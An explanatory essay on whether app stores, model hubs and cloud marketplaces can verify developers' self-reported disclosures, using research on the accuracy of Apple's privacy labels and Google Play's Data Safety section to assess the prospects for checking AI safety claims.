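# Can App Stores, Model Hubs and Cloud Marketplaces Verify AI Safety Disclosures? The Evidence from App Privacy Labels

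## What app stores, model hubs and cloud marketplaces could check

App stores, model hubs and cloud marketplaces distribute software and AI models that other companies make. Apple's App Store and Google Play distribute phone apps. Hugging Face, the best-known model hub, lets anyone upload an AI model for others to download, and cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to models that run in data centres. Each of these companies is a distribution gatekeeper, meaning it decides whether someone else's product may appear on its service. Many gatekeepers also show users a self-reported disclosure, which is a statement about the product written by its developer. The best-studied example is the privacy label, a short form on an app's store page about what data the app collects and why. (Google's version is the Data Safety section.) Privacy labels are often wrong. *SoK* (Pan,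 LaChance and colleagues, 2026), a review of 290 papers on privacy documents, found widespread inconsistencies.

AI developers now publish similar disclosures. A model card describes a model's training, intended use, test results and limits, and frontier labs write a longer version called a system card. More broadly, an AI safety disclosure is any statement by a developer about an AI system's risks, test results, safeguards, origin or safety procedures. It remains unclear whether a gatekeeper can verify such a statement, which means getting evidence for it beyond the developer's own word.

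### Why people look to gatekeepers

A gatekeeper such as an app store can already remove a product from the place where most people would look for it, which regulators find hard to do. According to Tech Policy Press' *The drive for age assurance is turning app stores into childhood regulators*, lawmakers worried about children online increasingly treat app stores and operating systems as "chokepoints" instead of trying to police every app.

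*Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) describes an early case of a model hub using the same power. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained a language model on posts from a notoriously hateful board of the forum 4chan and uploaded it to Hugging Face. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, was at first willing to leave the model up if Kilcher added disclaimers about its limits and disabled the features that let lay visitors run it with a click. Hugging Face staff later blocked all access to the model.

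Several researchers want gatekeepers to use this power to support disclosure. *Understanding the Challenges and Opportunities of Generative AI Apps* (2025), a study of user reviews, recommends that app stores make developers disclose their use of AI and "verify that training data sources are ethically obtained". It also suggests a "certification badge" for apps that meet AI regulatory standards. For model hubs, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes "platform-level verification requirements" as part of its answer to the objection that developers will flatter their own systems. It would also let hubs "remove, delist, or restrict access to models" for repeated misuse, but not for a false model card. The paper mostly leaves open how verification would work, and lists automated checks of safety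 claims against a model's behaviour as future work.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) goes into far more technical detail. It proposes that companies that rent out computing power act as "verifiers" of what their customers do and sometimes as "enforcers" who cut off customers that break the rules.

Legislators have also begun to impose duties on platforms. China's rules on labelling AI-made content, available in English as AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), have applied since September 2025. Under Article 7, an app store must ask developers whether their app offers generative AI and, if so, check the materials on how it labels its output. California's law will apply to model hubs from 1 January 2027. Under the text in AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025), a site that offers model weights or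 source code for download may not "knowingly make available" a generative AI system that fails to put the required disclosures in its output. Other parts of the Act took effect in August 2026, and the last take effect in 2028, according to the National Law Review.

Gorwa and Veale, warier than most, doubt that a small hub has the staff to be "a careful, fair and proportionate regulatory access point". They expect hubs to need outside help with the analysis.

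### What each gatekeeper holds

An app store holds each app's installable file, so its staff can unpack the file to look for SDKs (ready-made code from other companies, often for advertising or analytics). They can also run the app on a test phone and record what it sends over the network. They cannot check what happens to the data after it reaches the developer's server. This limit matters a good deal for AI apps, because a chatbot app is often just an interface to a model that runs elsewhere. A skill registry, which distributes add-on instructions and code for AI agents, is in much the same position.

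A model hub holds a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model, so a hub could in principle repeat many of the tests that a model card reports. But the weights come without the training data, and nobody can simply read the data's source from them. The hub also sees little of what happens after a download. Safety filters are typically separate code around the model, and Gorwa and Veale point out that a person who has the model can easily remove them.

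Model hubs differ in what they inspect at upload. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) compared the official documentation of several hubs and found that Hugging Face scans automatically for malware, ModelScope and OpenCSG do not, and OpenMMLab has maintainers review uploads. A malware scan looks for hostile code in the files and does not check whether the model card is true.

A cloud marketplace offers a running service, which customers reach through an API (application programming interface) that lets one program send requests to another and get answers back. The cloud company can send its own requests and grade the answers. What else it can see depends on whether it runs the weights on its own machines or only passes requests to the developer, who can change the model or the filters around it at any time.

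Heim and colleagues argue that a company renting out raw computing power could probably use billing and hardware data to distinguish training a model from its everyday use, and to measure how much computing each job consumed. But without direct access to a customer's code and data, the company could not confirm that the customer had run a particular safety evaluation. Their definition of a compute provider excludes services that sell ready-made models, so their proposal does not automatically apply to a marketplace.

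### Five kinds of AI safety disclosure

Developers make safety disclosures about very different things, and a gatekeeper that can check one kind may be helpless with another.

- Origin and licence: where a model came from and on what terms others may use it. The Chinese lab DeepSeek has released distilled models, which it made by training existing smaller models to imitate a larger one. As Chae and colleagues note, these come under both the permissive MIT licence and the licence of the model each one started from.
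- Test scores. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss, a pair of downloadable models from 2025, reports how well they held up against a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts that people write to get around a model's refusals.
- Safeguards in the deployed product. Civitai, a hub for image models that also generates images on its own site, told users in 2023 that it scanned the output of the models it hosts with Rekognition, an image classifier from Amazon.
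- Known limits and risks. Chae and colleagues give "may generate harmful content" as a typical line from a model card.
- Internal procedures, such as red-teaming (paying people to attack a system in order to find its weaknesses) or a safety framework. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, set out which dangerous capabilities the company would test for and what protections it would then adopt.

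Chae and colleagues argue that model cards should put a model's origins ahead of its test scores, because nobody can fully understand a model's safety properties without knowing which earlier systems shaped it. For example, a model's tendency to refuse certain requests may come from another company's model whose outputs were used in training. This seems right for readers of the card, but it is awkward for a hub that has to check the card, because a hub can rerun a test far more easily than it can reconstruct a model's origins.

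### Four depths of checking

Suppose the developer of a homework chatbot claims on its store page that the app blocks 99% of requests for instructions on self-harm, and that ten outside testers spent two weeks attacking it before launch. In fact, the app blocks 90% of these requests, and the only testers were three employees who spent an afternoon on it.

A presence check tests whether the required form exists and the developer has filled it in. It would catch a blank page. The chatbot passes because its form is complete, and it would still pass if it claimed 100%. Such a check could make things worse, because a store that rewards full forms gives developers a reason to write more without making anything safer. Chae and colleagues discuss this worry under the name "safetywashing".

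A consistency check compares one statement by the developer with another. If a post on the company's blog thanks "our three colleagues who tested the app", and this contradicts the developer's disclosure, the gatekeeper knows that at least one of the two statements is wrong, but not which. The check can't detect a false statement that the developer repeats in both places.

A behavioural test runs the product and compares what it does with what the disclosure claims. The research that Pan and colleagues reviewed covers both documents that contradict each other and documents that contradict the software. Suppose the gatekeeper sends the chatbot 1,000 requests for self-harm instructions. If the disclosure's claim to block 99% were true, about 10 would get through. About 100 do, which is too many to be explained by chance. With only ten requests, a chatbot that really blocked 99% would still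 let at least one through about 10% of the time, while one that blocked 90% would stop all ten about 35% of the time. A quick test by hand will therefore often clear the false claim and sometimes reject a true one. The developer can also reply that the gatekeeper picked unusually hard requests, since the disclosure never said which requests the 99% referred to. Behavioural testing also cannot show who tested the app before launch, however many requests the gatekeeper sends.

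The gatekeeper needs a records audit for that, which means an inspection of the developer's internal data, logs and procedures. An auditor who asks for the testers' contracts and reports will find none. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors do this kind of work at the leading AI companies, and it defines auditing as based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". The lowest of its four assurance levels involves some third-party testing with limited access and resembles the outside evaluations that AI labs already undergo, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). Even a thorough audit depends on the developer having kept honest records. Old records are also weak evidence of how the app behaves today, so an audit does not replace the behavioural test.

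How thoroughly an app store checks a disclosure can depend on a word or two of law. In the English translation of China's Article 7, app stores must "check materials" about labelling, and confirming that the materials are present might satisfy that duty. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China further regulates AI-generated content* interprets the same article as a duty to verify whether developers have implemented the labelling functions, which requires running the app.

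### Precision and recall

A human or automated checker can flag accurate labels and miss false ones. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct, and recall is the share of false labels that it catches. Suppose 20 of 100 apps have false labels, and a checker flags 15 apps, 12 of them correctly. Its precision is 12 out of 15, or 80%, and its recall is 12 out of 20, or 60%.

Precision also depends on how common false labels are. The checker above wrongly flagged 3 of the 80 honest apps. If it checked 1,000 apps with the same error rates, and only 10 had false labels, it would catch 6 of them and wrongly flag about 37 of the 990 honest apps. Precision would drop from 80% to about 14%, and a store that removed every flagged app would mostly be removing honest ones. A checker that works well on a sample with many false labels may therefore work badly across a whole store.

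Recall is harder to measure because it depends on how many errors the checker missed. Counting those errors usually requires someone to examine a sample of products by a slower and better method.

### Four questions for every case

Gatekeepers can observe only some of what developers disclose. A model hub can check a test score by rerunning the test, but an app store cannot observe whether a company on another continent deletes its chat logs. Some checks that look independent rely on the developer's word. Civitai promised manual approval for certain sensitive models, but Gorwa and Veale found that it seemed to apply this only when the uploader had tagged the model as representing a real person or a minor, which an uploader with bad intentions will not do.

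A platform can prove a disclosure wrong only if its wording is precise enough. The warning "may generate harmful content" can never be false, and reasonable people might disagree about whether training data was "ethically obtained". Gorwa and Veale raise the same problem with a family of AI licences that forbid undeclared "realistic" depictions of people, since it is unclear how a hub could decide which images count. A test score comes closest to a provable statement, provided the developer names the test, its version and the settings.

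The version of a product that a gatekeeper checks may not be the version people later use. *Wyden, Markey, Lujan Question Tech Companies Over Proliferation of 'Nudify' Apps* (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, 2026) reports that makers of "nudify" apps, which create fake nude images of real people, commonly pass review with a harmless app and add the forbidden tool in an update. Wyden and two other US senators have asked how well Apple and Google can "monitor apps after approval". Downloaded model weights are easier to check in one respect, because a digital fingerprint of the file shows whether two copies are identical. But other people retrain models and upload the results, and the original safety disclosure may be missing from the new version or no longer accurate for it. When customers use a model through an API, it may change without any sign to them.

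Gatekeepers have reasons both to look for false disclosures and to avoid finding them. Checking costs money, and some gatekeepers have little of it. Gorwa and Veale note that Civitai reportedly had fewer than ten staff. A store that earns a share of an app's sales loses that income when it removes the app. Clouds may have more at stake. Heim and colleagues note Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and the ties that Amazon and Google have with Anthropic, and a cloud that exposed a partner's false safety claim would hurt its own business. Concern for their reputation and the threat of legal penalties give gatekeepers a reason to check, but the law can also discourage checking. California's penalty is $5,000 per violation, and a model hub breaks the rule only if it "knowingly" offers a system without the required disclosures, so a hub that never tests the models it hosts can more easily say it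 did not know.

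## Apple's privacy labels

Apple introduced its privacy label in December 2020 and now requires one from every developer who submits a new app or an update. The form has four layers. The first has four categories: data used for tracking, data linked to the user's identity, data not linked to it, and "Data Not Collected". Tracking means passing the app's data to a data broker, or combining it with other companies' data to target or measure advertising. The second layer lists six purposes: third-party advertising, the developer's own advertising or marketing, analytics, personalisation, app functionality and "other purposes". The third lists 14 types of data, such as contact information, and the fourth lists 32 specific items, such as an email address. A developer who picks "Data Not Collected" has nothing more to fill in, and the app gets a blue tick.

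Under Apple's definition, an app collects data only if the data leaves the device and the developer or a partner keeps it for longer than they need to answer the request. A weather app therefore doesn't collect location data if it sends a phone's location to a server to get a forecast and no record of the location is kept. Developers must also declare what their SDKs collect. Developers may leave out some data that users knowingly enter, provided the app collects it only occasionally, outside its main function, and not for tracking.

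Testers can easily check the first half of that definition by recording the data a phone sends over a network, but the second half is harder to check because only the company that receives the data knows how long it keeps it.

### What Apple has said about its checks

In early 2021, each label carried a notice that the information "has not been verified by Apple", according to PhoneArena's *Some iOS app developers appear to be posting misleading App Privacy Labels*. Around the same time, an Apple spokeswoman told the Washington Post that the company "conducts routine and ongoing audits" and works with developers to correct mistakes. Apple could reject future updates of an app with a false label or remove the app.

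Both statements could be true if Apple audits only some labels, but the company didn't say how many it audits. Geoffrey Fowler, the Post's technology columnist, had found more than a dozen false labels using software that logs an app's traffic. He asked Apple how many bad apps it had caught, and 9to5Mac quotes him as saying Apple wouldn't answer.

In a letter to Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce (2021) also asked how Apple chose apps to audit, how many it had audited and how many of those had false labels. The committee noted that about a third of the apps Fowler tested that claimed to collect no data had inaccurate labels, including a "slime simulator" rated for children of four and over that shared identifying information with large tech companies. It set a deadline of 23 February, but Apple does not appear to have published an answer. On the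 day of the deadline, MacRumors' *Apple Offers Developers Clarification on Some App Privacy Data Reporting Requirements* (2021) reported that Apple had clarified some of its instructions but still did not check what each app submitted.

In *Keeping Privacy Labels Honest*, Koch, Wessels and colleagues (2022) looked up 11,074 popular apps in the German App Store in November 2021. Nearly half had no label, because Apple asked for one only when a developer next updated the app. Even a simple check for whether each app had a label would have caught these. The researchers also found 713 apps whose labels said they collected a device's ID number without linking it to the user. They consider this impossible, since the number identifies the user's phone. A web form could automatically flag such an answer with almost no effort.

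### Running apps to test their labels

*Lalaine* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool of the same name that runs iPhone apps and compares the data they send with the data their labels declare.

The researchers first downloaded 366,685 apps from the US App Store between October 2021 and April 2022. They couldn't run them all, so they looked for two warning signs. A quick search of each app's code found that 161,262 apps used iOS functions that return data covered by the label, such as the phone's location. Other software compared each label with the app's privacy policy and found a mismatch in 53,376 apps. About 194,000 apps had at least one warning sign, and the researchers drew 6,332 of them for full testing.

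The researchers then ran each of these apps for three minutes on one of four jailbroken iPhones, which had Apple's restrictions removed. A program read the text on the screen and tapped buttons as a user might. The tool recorded what the iOS functions returned to the app, and a proxy decrypted the app's network traffic. If the same value appeared in both places, the app had sent that data. The TED app, for example, requested the phone's advertising identifier, and the same 32-digit code appeared in its traffic. For data that does not come from iOS functions, the tool searched the traffic for 197 keywords such as "blood_type".

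The purpose is harder to work out because the traffic doesn't show it directly. The researchers used a machine-learning model to infer it from 13 clues, including who received the data, which part of the app's code had asked for it, and how often. They trained the model on traffic from 259 well-known apps, 113 of them made by Apple. They took the correct answers partly from those apps' privacy labels, so the model's guesses depend in part on what other developers reported. When the researchers checked 1,000 of the guesses by hand, 94.3% were right.

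Finally, the tool compared each item and purpose with the label and sorted errors into three types. Take an app that sends a device ID for both analytics and advertising:

- If the label does not mention the device ID at all, that is neglect disclosure.
- If the label says the device ID serves only app functionality, that is contrary disclosure. A real purpose is missing, and the label gives one that the tool did not observe.
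- If the label mentions analytics but not advertising, that is inadequate disclosure. What the label says is true but incomplete.

Of the 6,332 apps, 1,230 crashed or otherwise couldn't be tested, often because they detected the jailbreak or blocked interception of their traffic. Of the 5,102 that ran, 3,423 (67%) had at least one error in their labels. The most common error was neglect, found in 3,281 apps, followed by contrary disclosure in 1,628 and inadequate disclosure in 677. Some apps had more than one type of error.

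The researchers picked apps that looked suspect, so the 67% is not an estimate for the whole App Store. They also tested 400 apps with neither warning sign, and the tool flagged only 9.75% of those. Weighting each group's error rate by its size gives a rate of roughly 40% for all 366,685 apps, which is still very high for a form whose only purpose is to inform people.

### How much the tool missed

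To test Lalaine, Xiao and colleagues picked 100 of the 6,332 apps at random and had people work through every screen they could reach. The test succeeded for 81 apps, and 64 of them (79%) had a false label. Lalaine flagged 49 of the 81, 46 of them correctly, for a precision of 94%. The paper reports a recall of 76.5%, but that figure counts the three false alarms as successes. Without them, recall is 46 out of 64, or 72%. The tool found 72 of the 122 individual errors, or 59%.

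Most of the errors the tool missed were behind screens it never reached. In a separate comparison on 100 apps, three minutes of automatic tapping produced 61% of the distinct network traffic that a person produced in the same time. Logins were a particular problem. In a 2022 preprint, Xiao and colleagues traced 34 of the missed errors to 27 apps that required a code sent by email or phone.

Koch and colleagues had used a much simpler method. They took the top 100 apps in each of 22 categories, which left 1,687 apps after removing duplicates. They planted recognisable data on an iPhone, such as a made-up device name, then left each app open for a minute without touching it and looked for the data in the traffic. They found 276 apps sending data that their labels did not declare. That is 16% of the apps, but 641 had no label and the status of another 30 was unknown, so the rate among apps with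 labels was about 27%. The item that apps sent most often was the operating system version, which is hardly sensitive, though Apple's form has a place to declare it.

Xiong, Simhadri and colleagues (2026), in *AVP-Inspect*, tested apps for the Apple Vision Pro headset. Because external software cannot control the headset, they strapped it to a make-up training head, built a device that posed as a Bluetooth mouse, and used small motors to press the physical buttons. They ran each app for up to 20 minutes. Of 324 apps, 188 (58%) sent data that they had failed to disclose properly in a label, a privacy policy or a privacy manifest file.

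| Study | How the apps ran | Apps with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Koch and colleagues | One minute, untouched | 276 of 1,016 with labels (27%) |
| Xiao and colleagues | Three minutes of automatic tapping | 3,423 of 5,102 (67%) |
| Xiao and colleagues | By hand, every reachable screen | 64 of 81 (79%) |
| Xiong and colleagues | Up to 20 minutes of automatic exploration, on a headset | 188 of 324 (58%), in any of three documents |

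On iPhones, studies that put more effort into testing found higher error rates, but other differences between the studies explain some of the rise. Koch and colleagues tested popular apps rather than suspect ones, and counted only missing data, not wrong purposes. Excluding wrong purposes lowers Lalaine's 67% only to 64%. The Vision Pro figure doesn't fit the pattern, but it comes from a small and unusual set of apps, 77 of which sent no traffic.

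Comparisons of test methods on the same apps are more convincing. Among the 81 apps that Xiao and colleagues tested both with the tool and by hand, the tool correctly identified 46 false labels and manual testing found 64. On the Vision Pro, 50 apps made 1,276 distinct network requests when the robot explored them and 405 when it left them alone for the same length of time. So a quick test that finds nothing is weak evidence that a label is true. An AI system would probably be even harder to verify this way, because a chatbot accepts any sentence, whereas a phone app has a limited number of screens.

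Running apps for longer helps only up to a point. When Xiong and colleagues ran three apps for an hour, at least 95% of the requests appeared in the first 20 minutes. Their robot also found 151 of the 157 violations (96%) that people had found by hand in the 50 apps. Both counts used the same rules for what counted as a violation, so the comparison shows that the robot reached the right screens but doesn't test whether the rules were right.

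### Checking labels against privacy policies

Reading documents would take far less effort than running apps. *Honesty is the Best Policy* (Ali, Balash and colleagues, 2024) compared the labels of 474,669 apps with their privacy policies, using language models trained to extract data practices from the policies. For about 228,000 apps, or 48%, the policy suggested that the developer collected more data linked to users than the label declared. Among apps labelled "Data Not Collected", 97% had a policy that indicated otherwise.

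Some of the labels in that 97% may still be accurate. Many developers copy their privacy policies from templates, which Ali and colleagues name as one likely source of the mismatches. A template written to protect a company from lawsuits may mention every kind of data the company could collect, and an app that collects nothing might still use one.

Agreement between an app's label and its privacy policy is not good evidence that the label is accurate either. Among the apps whose code used the relevant iOS functions, Lalaine found false labels in 72% of those whose policy agreed with the label and in 66% of those whose policy disagreed. A developer who doesn't know that an app sends some kind of data will leave it out of both documents. The two studies also differ on how common mismatches are. The software that Xiao and colleagues used found them in only 15% of apps. Ali and colleagues suggest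 using their system as a "first-order check" to warn developers of possible errors, which seems the right use for it, but it would be a poor basis for removing an app.

### Why the labels are wrong

Much of the undeclared data goes to companies other than the developer. In games, 97% of the data that labels left out went to third parties, usually through SDKs. Developers are responsible for declaring this data, but they did not write the SDK code that sends it.

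Some SDK makers publish guides on how to fill in the label. Xiao and colleagues found guides for 18 of the 30 most popular SDKs in their sample, and built small apps to test what each SDK collected. Eleven of the 18 guides were wrong, incomplete or vague (the preprint counted 14). For example, the analytics SDK Flurry collected users' precise location by default, but its guide did not tell developers to declare it. The researchers found 76 apps with false labels that sent location data to Flurry. Facebook said in its guide that it "may" receive certain data, although its SDK sent identifiers and approximate location unless the developer switched this off. Of 908 apps with the Facebook SDK, 694 did not disclose the data it collected.

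Other developers never see their app's code. A small business can order an app from an app builder, a company that generates apps automatically, and the builder may also fill in the label. Xiao and colleagues traced 133 apps with false labels to nine app builders. One builder, Appy Pie, made 15 of these apps, all labeled as collecting no data. One of the 15, an app for a beauty clinic, sent its users' precise location to a server Appy Pie owned.

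Apple's own rules account for some of the errors and gaps in the labels. The form has a "Device ID" category but doesn't fully list the identifiers that belong in it. The developers of 376 apps failed to declare an identifier that Apple gives to each app vendor, possibly because they did not think of it as a device ID. Another 140 apps declared precise location as coarse location. The rules also leave a loophole for browsing, because developers must declare data they collect through web pages inside the app but not data collected when users browse the open web. A Brazilian bank's app opened the user's browser with the phone's exact coordinates attached to the web address, and the page then passed them on to advertising companies. Xiao and colleagues found 169 apps that sent sensitive data through the browser in this way.

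Labels also go out of date. *Because I didn't touch these and even don't know why I should* (Alsahdi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) followed 926,240 apps from 2021 and found that fewer than 6% had changed their label in about four years. Most of the changes disclosed more, and 42% added tracking for the first time, but they did not bring the labels much closer to the apps' privacy policies.

### Mistake or deception

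Most of this inaccuracy seems to come from ignorance. Alsahdi and colleagues also emailed 7,000 developers and interviewed 19, and they attributed wrong and outdated labels more to uncertainty, poor tools and divided responsibility than to intent. When Xiong and colleagues reported their findings to 119 developers, ten replied. Four said they had relied on what SDK makers told them, and two agreed to improve their disclosures.

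This evidence is limited because a developer who lies on a label is unlikely to volunteer for an interview about it. Only 128 of the 7,000 developers answered the email. Many of them described the label as a useful marketing tool, which gives them a reason to resolve any doubt in their own favour.

Some cases are hard to attribute to a developer's ignorance of what an SDK does. An app for members of a trade union sent fields for social security numbers and employee IDs to OneSignal, a company that handles notifications. OneSignal receives such data only if the developer writes code to send it, so the developer must have known about it at some point. Xiao and colleagues also found 347 apps that declared data as necessary for "app functionality" but used it for advertising. They suspect that some of these developers meant to deceive, because users object less to sharing data for a feature than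 for adverts. But the purposes assigned by the tool were guesses, and a careless developer might well regard everything in an app as part of its functionality.

It would help to know whether honest developers also mistakenly declare data they never collect, but a traffic test can't show this, because data that didn't appear in a three-minute test might appear later. So nearly all the errors that researchers count make the app look better than it is, whether or not developers intend that.

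Apple can act without knowing whether developers mislabel their apps deliberately or by mistake. A user whose location goes to an advertiser is no better off if the false label was an honest mistake. Intent matters more for choosing a remedy. Threatening to remove apps might deter developers who lie, but it won't help a confused developer find out what an SDK such as Flurry collects. Apple could test the 30 most popular SDKs itself and publish the results, which would take far less work than testing every app.

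### What it would cost to test every app

Lalaine took 185 seconds per app, 180 to run the app and five to analyse the results. At that rate, testing all 366,685 apps would take about 785 days on one phone, or about eight days on 100 phones.

In practice it would take longer, because installing and removing apps also takes time. The researchers' four phones together processed about 600 apps a day. At that pace the job would take nearly 2,450 phone-days, or just over three weeks on 100 phones. The 926,240 apps in the 2024 sample would take about two months. A store could save time by skipping apps without warning signs, as the researchers did. But if their sample is representative, the store would miss almost 17,000 flaggable labels among the 172,000 apps it skipped.

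These numbers are small for a company that makes the phones. Apple would also avoid some of the researchers' difficulties. It controls iOS, so it could record an app's behaviour without a jailbreak that the app might detect, and it already asks developers for a demo account when an app needs a login.

Staff time is the main expense. Xiong and colleagues spent about 48 person-hours exploring and analysing 50 Vision Pro apps by hand, or nearly an hour each. At that rate, checking 366,685 apps would take about 175 people a year. It would be more sensible to run the tool first and have staff confirm what it flags. At a 40% flag rate, they would still have to check around 150,000 apps, which would take about 70 people a year.

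Skipping the human step would lead to many false accusations. If 6% of the flags were wrong, as in the hand-tested sample, about 9,000 apps would face a penalty despite having accurate labels. The share of wrong flags could well be higher, because nearly four in five apps in that sample had false labels, and precision drops where false labels are rarer. The sample included only 17 apps with accurate labels, and the tool wrongly flagged three of them.

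But all three of those mistakes came from guessing the purpose. The tool was right 99.8% of the time when it only had to identify which data an app was sending. A store that enforced only the rule against omitting data would therefore avoid most false alarms and would still have caught 3,281 of the 3,423 apps that Lalaine flagged. Developers would continue to dispute definitions. Four of the ten who answered Xiong and colleagues disagreed with how the researchers had classified their data or denied that the app had sent it at all, and a developer can always reply that the company received the data but did not keep it.

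Apple could also start with a smaller check, searching the data apps send for the advertising identifier. Koch and colleagues point out that this identifier is a single known value, so it is easy to search for, and that iOS can tell when an app asks for it without the user's permission. In their one-minute tests, 70 apps tried to send the identifier without declaring that they used identifiers for tracking. Alternatively, Apple could test a random sample of apps. Testing a thousand would take one phone a week and, at the rates above, would find about 400 false labels. If Apple's "routine and ongoing audits" were anything like this, the company has known for years that a large share of its labels are wrong.

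Apple reproduced the findings when Xiong and colleagues sent it their evidence, so it is hard to blame unverified labels on a lack of capacity. Apple probably has little to gain from verifying them. Verification would make it answerable for every remaining error and put it in conflict with a large share of the developers in its store, while leaving labels unverified does it almost no harm. This is a guess about motives, but it fits with the disclaimer on the label and with Apple's silence about its audits.

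### Privacy manifests and the rule on third-party AI

Since May 2024 Apple has also required a privacy manifest, a file inside the app that lists the data the app collects, the domains it uses for tracking and its reasons for using certain sensitive iOS functions. The file is mainly for automated checks during app review, and users never see it. Makers of widely used SDKs must supply one too. This addresses the right problem, because app developers often don't know what data an SDK collects, while its maker does.

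But manifests are also self-reported. Only 84 of the 324 Vision Pro apps had one, and Xiong and colleagues found errors in 41 of those. Twenty-three of the 84 apps declared that they did no tracking but sent data to known tracking domains. Only 30 of the 84 listed the data they collect. Software can read manifests much more easily than privacy policies, and Apple could automatically compare the listed domains with an app's traffic, yet apps with these errors passed review. Xiong and colleagues recommend that Apple verify declarations by running apps continually and audit SDKs directly.

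In November 2025, Apple revised its review guidelines to require developers to clearly disclose where personal data goes when they share it with third parties, specifically including third-party AI (Sifaoui, 2025, *Apple updates App Store rules on data use, age-gating, external software*). Apple may remove apps that share data without consent.

How well Apple could check this depends on how the developer built the app. If a diary app sends its users' entries straight from the phone to an AI company's servers, the destination shows up in the traffic, and a test like Lalaine would detect it. But the app can just as easily send the entries to the developer's own server, which then forwards them to the AI company. Apple would see only the first transfer, which looks like an ordinary backup. To learn about the second, it would have to ask the developer or inspect the developer's records.

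## Google Play's Data Safety section

Google's version of the privacy label, the Data Safety section, became mandatory in July 2022 for nearly every app on Google Play, including apps that collect no data. The form covers 38 types of data in 14 categories, from precise location to crash logs. For each type, developers declare whether the app collects it, shares it, or both, whether users can refuse, and which of seven purposes the data serves. They also declare whether the app encrypts the data it sends and whether users can have their data deleted.

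Apple's label centres on tracking and identity, while Google's form separates collecting data from sharing it. Google tells developers that an app collects data when it sends the data off the phone, and shares data when the data goes to a third party. Sharing includes later transfers from the developer's server to another company's, which no test on a phone can detect.

Both definitions have exemptions. Developers need not declare data that stays on the phone, or messages that only the sender and recipient can decrypt. They also need not declare a transfer as sharing in four cases:

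- The recipient is a "service provider", which processes the data only on the developer's behalf.
- The law requires the transfer.
- The user started the transfer and would expect it, or agreed to it after a clear explanation inside the app.
- The data is fully anonymous.

Suppose an app for runners sends its users' routes to a cloud company for storage. Google doesn't count this as sharing, because the company is a service provider. It does count as sharing if the app sends the same routes to an advertising network that builds profiles across many apps. The traffic leaving the phone could look much the same in both cases, because they differ in what the recipient may do with the data.

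The rules can also be hard to follow. Like Apple, Google exempts data that a server uses briefly and does not keep. According to one passage of Google's help page, developers should enter such data on the form, although users won't see it, but according to an answer further down, they can leave it out.

Google is more open than Apple about how little it checks. It states on its help page that app review is "not designed to verify the accuracy and completeness" of the declarations, and that developers alone are responsible for them. It tells developers this is because "only you possess all the information required", which is true of what happens on a developer's server but much less true of what leaves the phone. If Google learns of a false declaration, it tells the developer to fix it, and it can block updates or remove the app.

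### Running almost 5,000 apps

*Abandon All Hope Ye Who Enter Here* (2024), by Arkalakis, Diamantaris and colleagues, is the largest test of whether the labels match what apps do. They ran almost 5,000 free Android apps and concluded that 81% misrepresented their data practices. Arkalakis's master's thesis of the same title (2023) describes the work in more detail.

The researchers took up to 250 of the top apps in each of 20 categories. Software tapped through each app for five minutes on a Pixel phone, logging in with a Google account where it could. After a pilot in September 2022, they repeated the test in March, June and September 2023.

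They tested collection by recording which Android functions each app called. They had matched 94 functions to types of data on Google's form, so an app failed if, for example, it called a location function without declaring that it collected location. To test sharing, they intercepted the app's traffic and searched it for known values, such as the phone's advertising identifier or a made-up name. In September 2023, 69% of the apps failed the collection test, 44% failed the sharing test, and 81% failed at least one.

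Only 81 of the 3,363 apps with an error in March had none in June, while 72 apps that had been error-free in March had an error in June.

Third-party code caused 59% of the collection errors and the developer's own code caused 41%. The 41% may be too high, because the researchers counted any library missing from their list as the developer's own code. Google's android.gms caused errors in 1,163 apps, more than any other third-party library. Arkalakis also tested 99 apps that Google publishes and found errors in 47, none of them due to third-party code.

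Twelve apps whose labels listed a secure connection sent personal data without encryption. The number is small, but these are among the clearest labeling errors the study found, because the traffic contradicts the label regardless of how "sharing" is defined.

### How Skype passed and failed

The 81% depends heavily on such decisions. Google counts data as collected only if it leaves the phone, but the collection test counted any call to a function that returns the data. One function on the researchers' list returns the phone's temperature. A game might call it to avoid overheating and never send the reading off the phone, so its developer would not have to declare it.

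Skype shows the problem with the sharing test. In all three rounds in 2023, it passed the collection test, because it had declared every type of data the researchers saw it read, but failed the sharing test. In March, the researchers found six values in its traffic, belonging to two types of data that its label did not list as shared.

Arkalakis objects that Skype did not declare that the data was "also sent over the network". But Google defines collected data as data that leaves the phone, so Skype had already disclosed this by declaring the data as collected. The label was false only if the data went to a third party and no exemption applied. The thesis doesn't establish this, and Arkalakis accepts that some popular apps may comply with Google's "relaxed" rules. Skype's label therefore passed one test and failed another, but it may have been correct under Google's rules.

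The exemption for consent matters less than one might expect, because 80% of the apps that never asked for consent still had an error. The paper also reports that 78.6% of the apps that ask for consent disregard the user's choice, but in most of those apps, the software found no button for refusing. In the September round, about 8% of the apps that asked for consent kept running after the user refused and still had an undeclared practice. Another 10% had an undeclared practice but closed when the user refused.

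### What a million forms show

In *Unpacking Privacy Labels*, Khandelwal, Nayak and colleagues mostly studied the forms themselves. They took ten snapshots of Google Play between June 2022 and May 2023 and analysed the 1.1 million apps with at least 1,000 downloads. Ten months after the deadline, only 46.8% had a label. The share rose with downloads, from 39% of the least downloaded apps to 100% of those with over ten billion.

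To look for under-reporting, Khandelwal and colleagues searched for third-party libraries in the code of the 15,000 most popular apps that declared no sharing. They found advertising or analytics libraries in 42% and consider this clear evidence of under-reporting. That seems too strong, because Google lists an analytics company that works solely for the developer as a typical service provider. Some of these apps may therefore have had nothing to declare, though this is less likely for those with advertising libraries.

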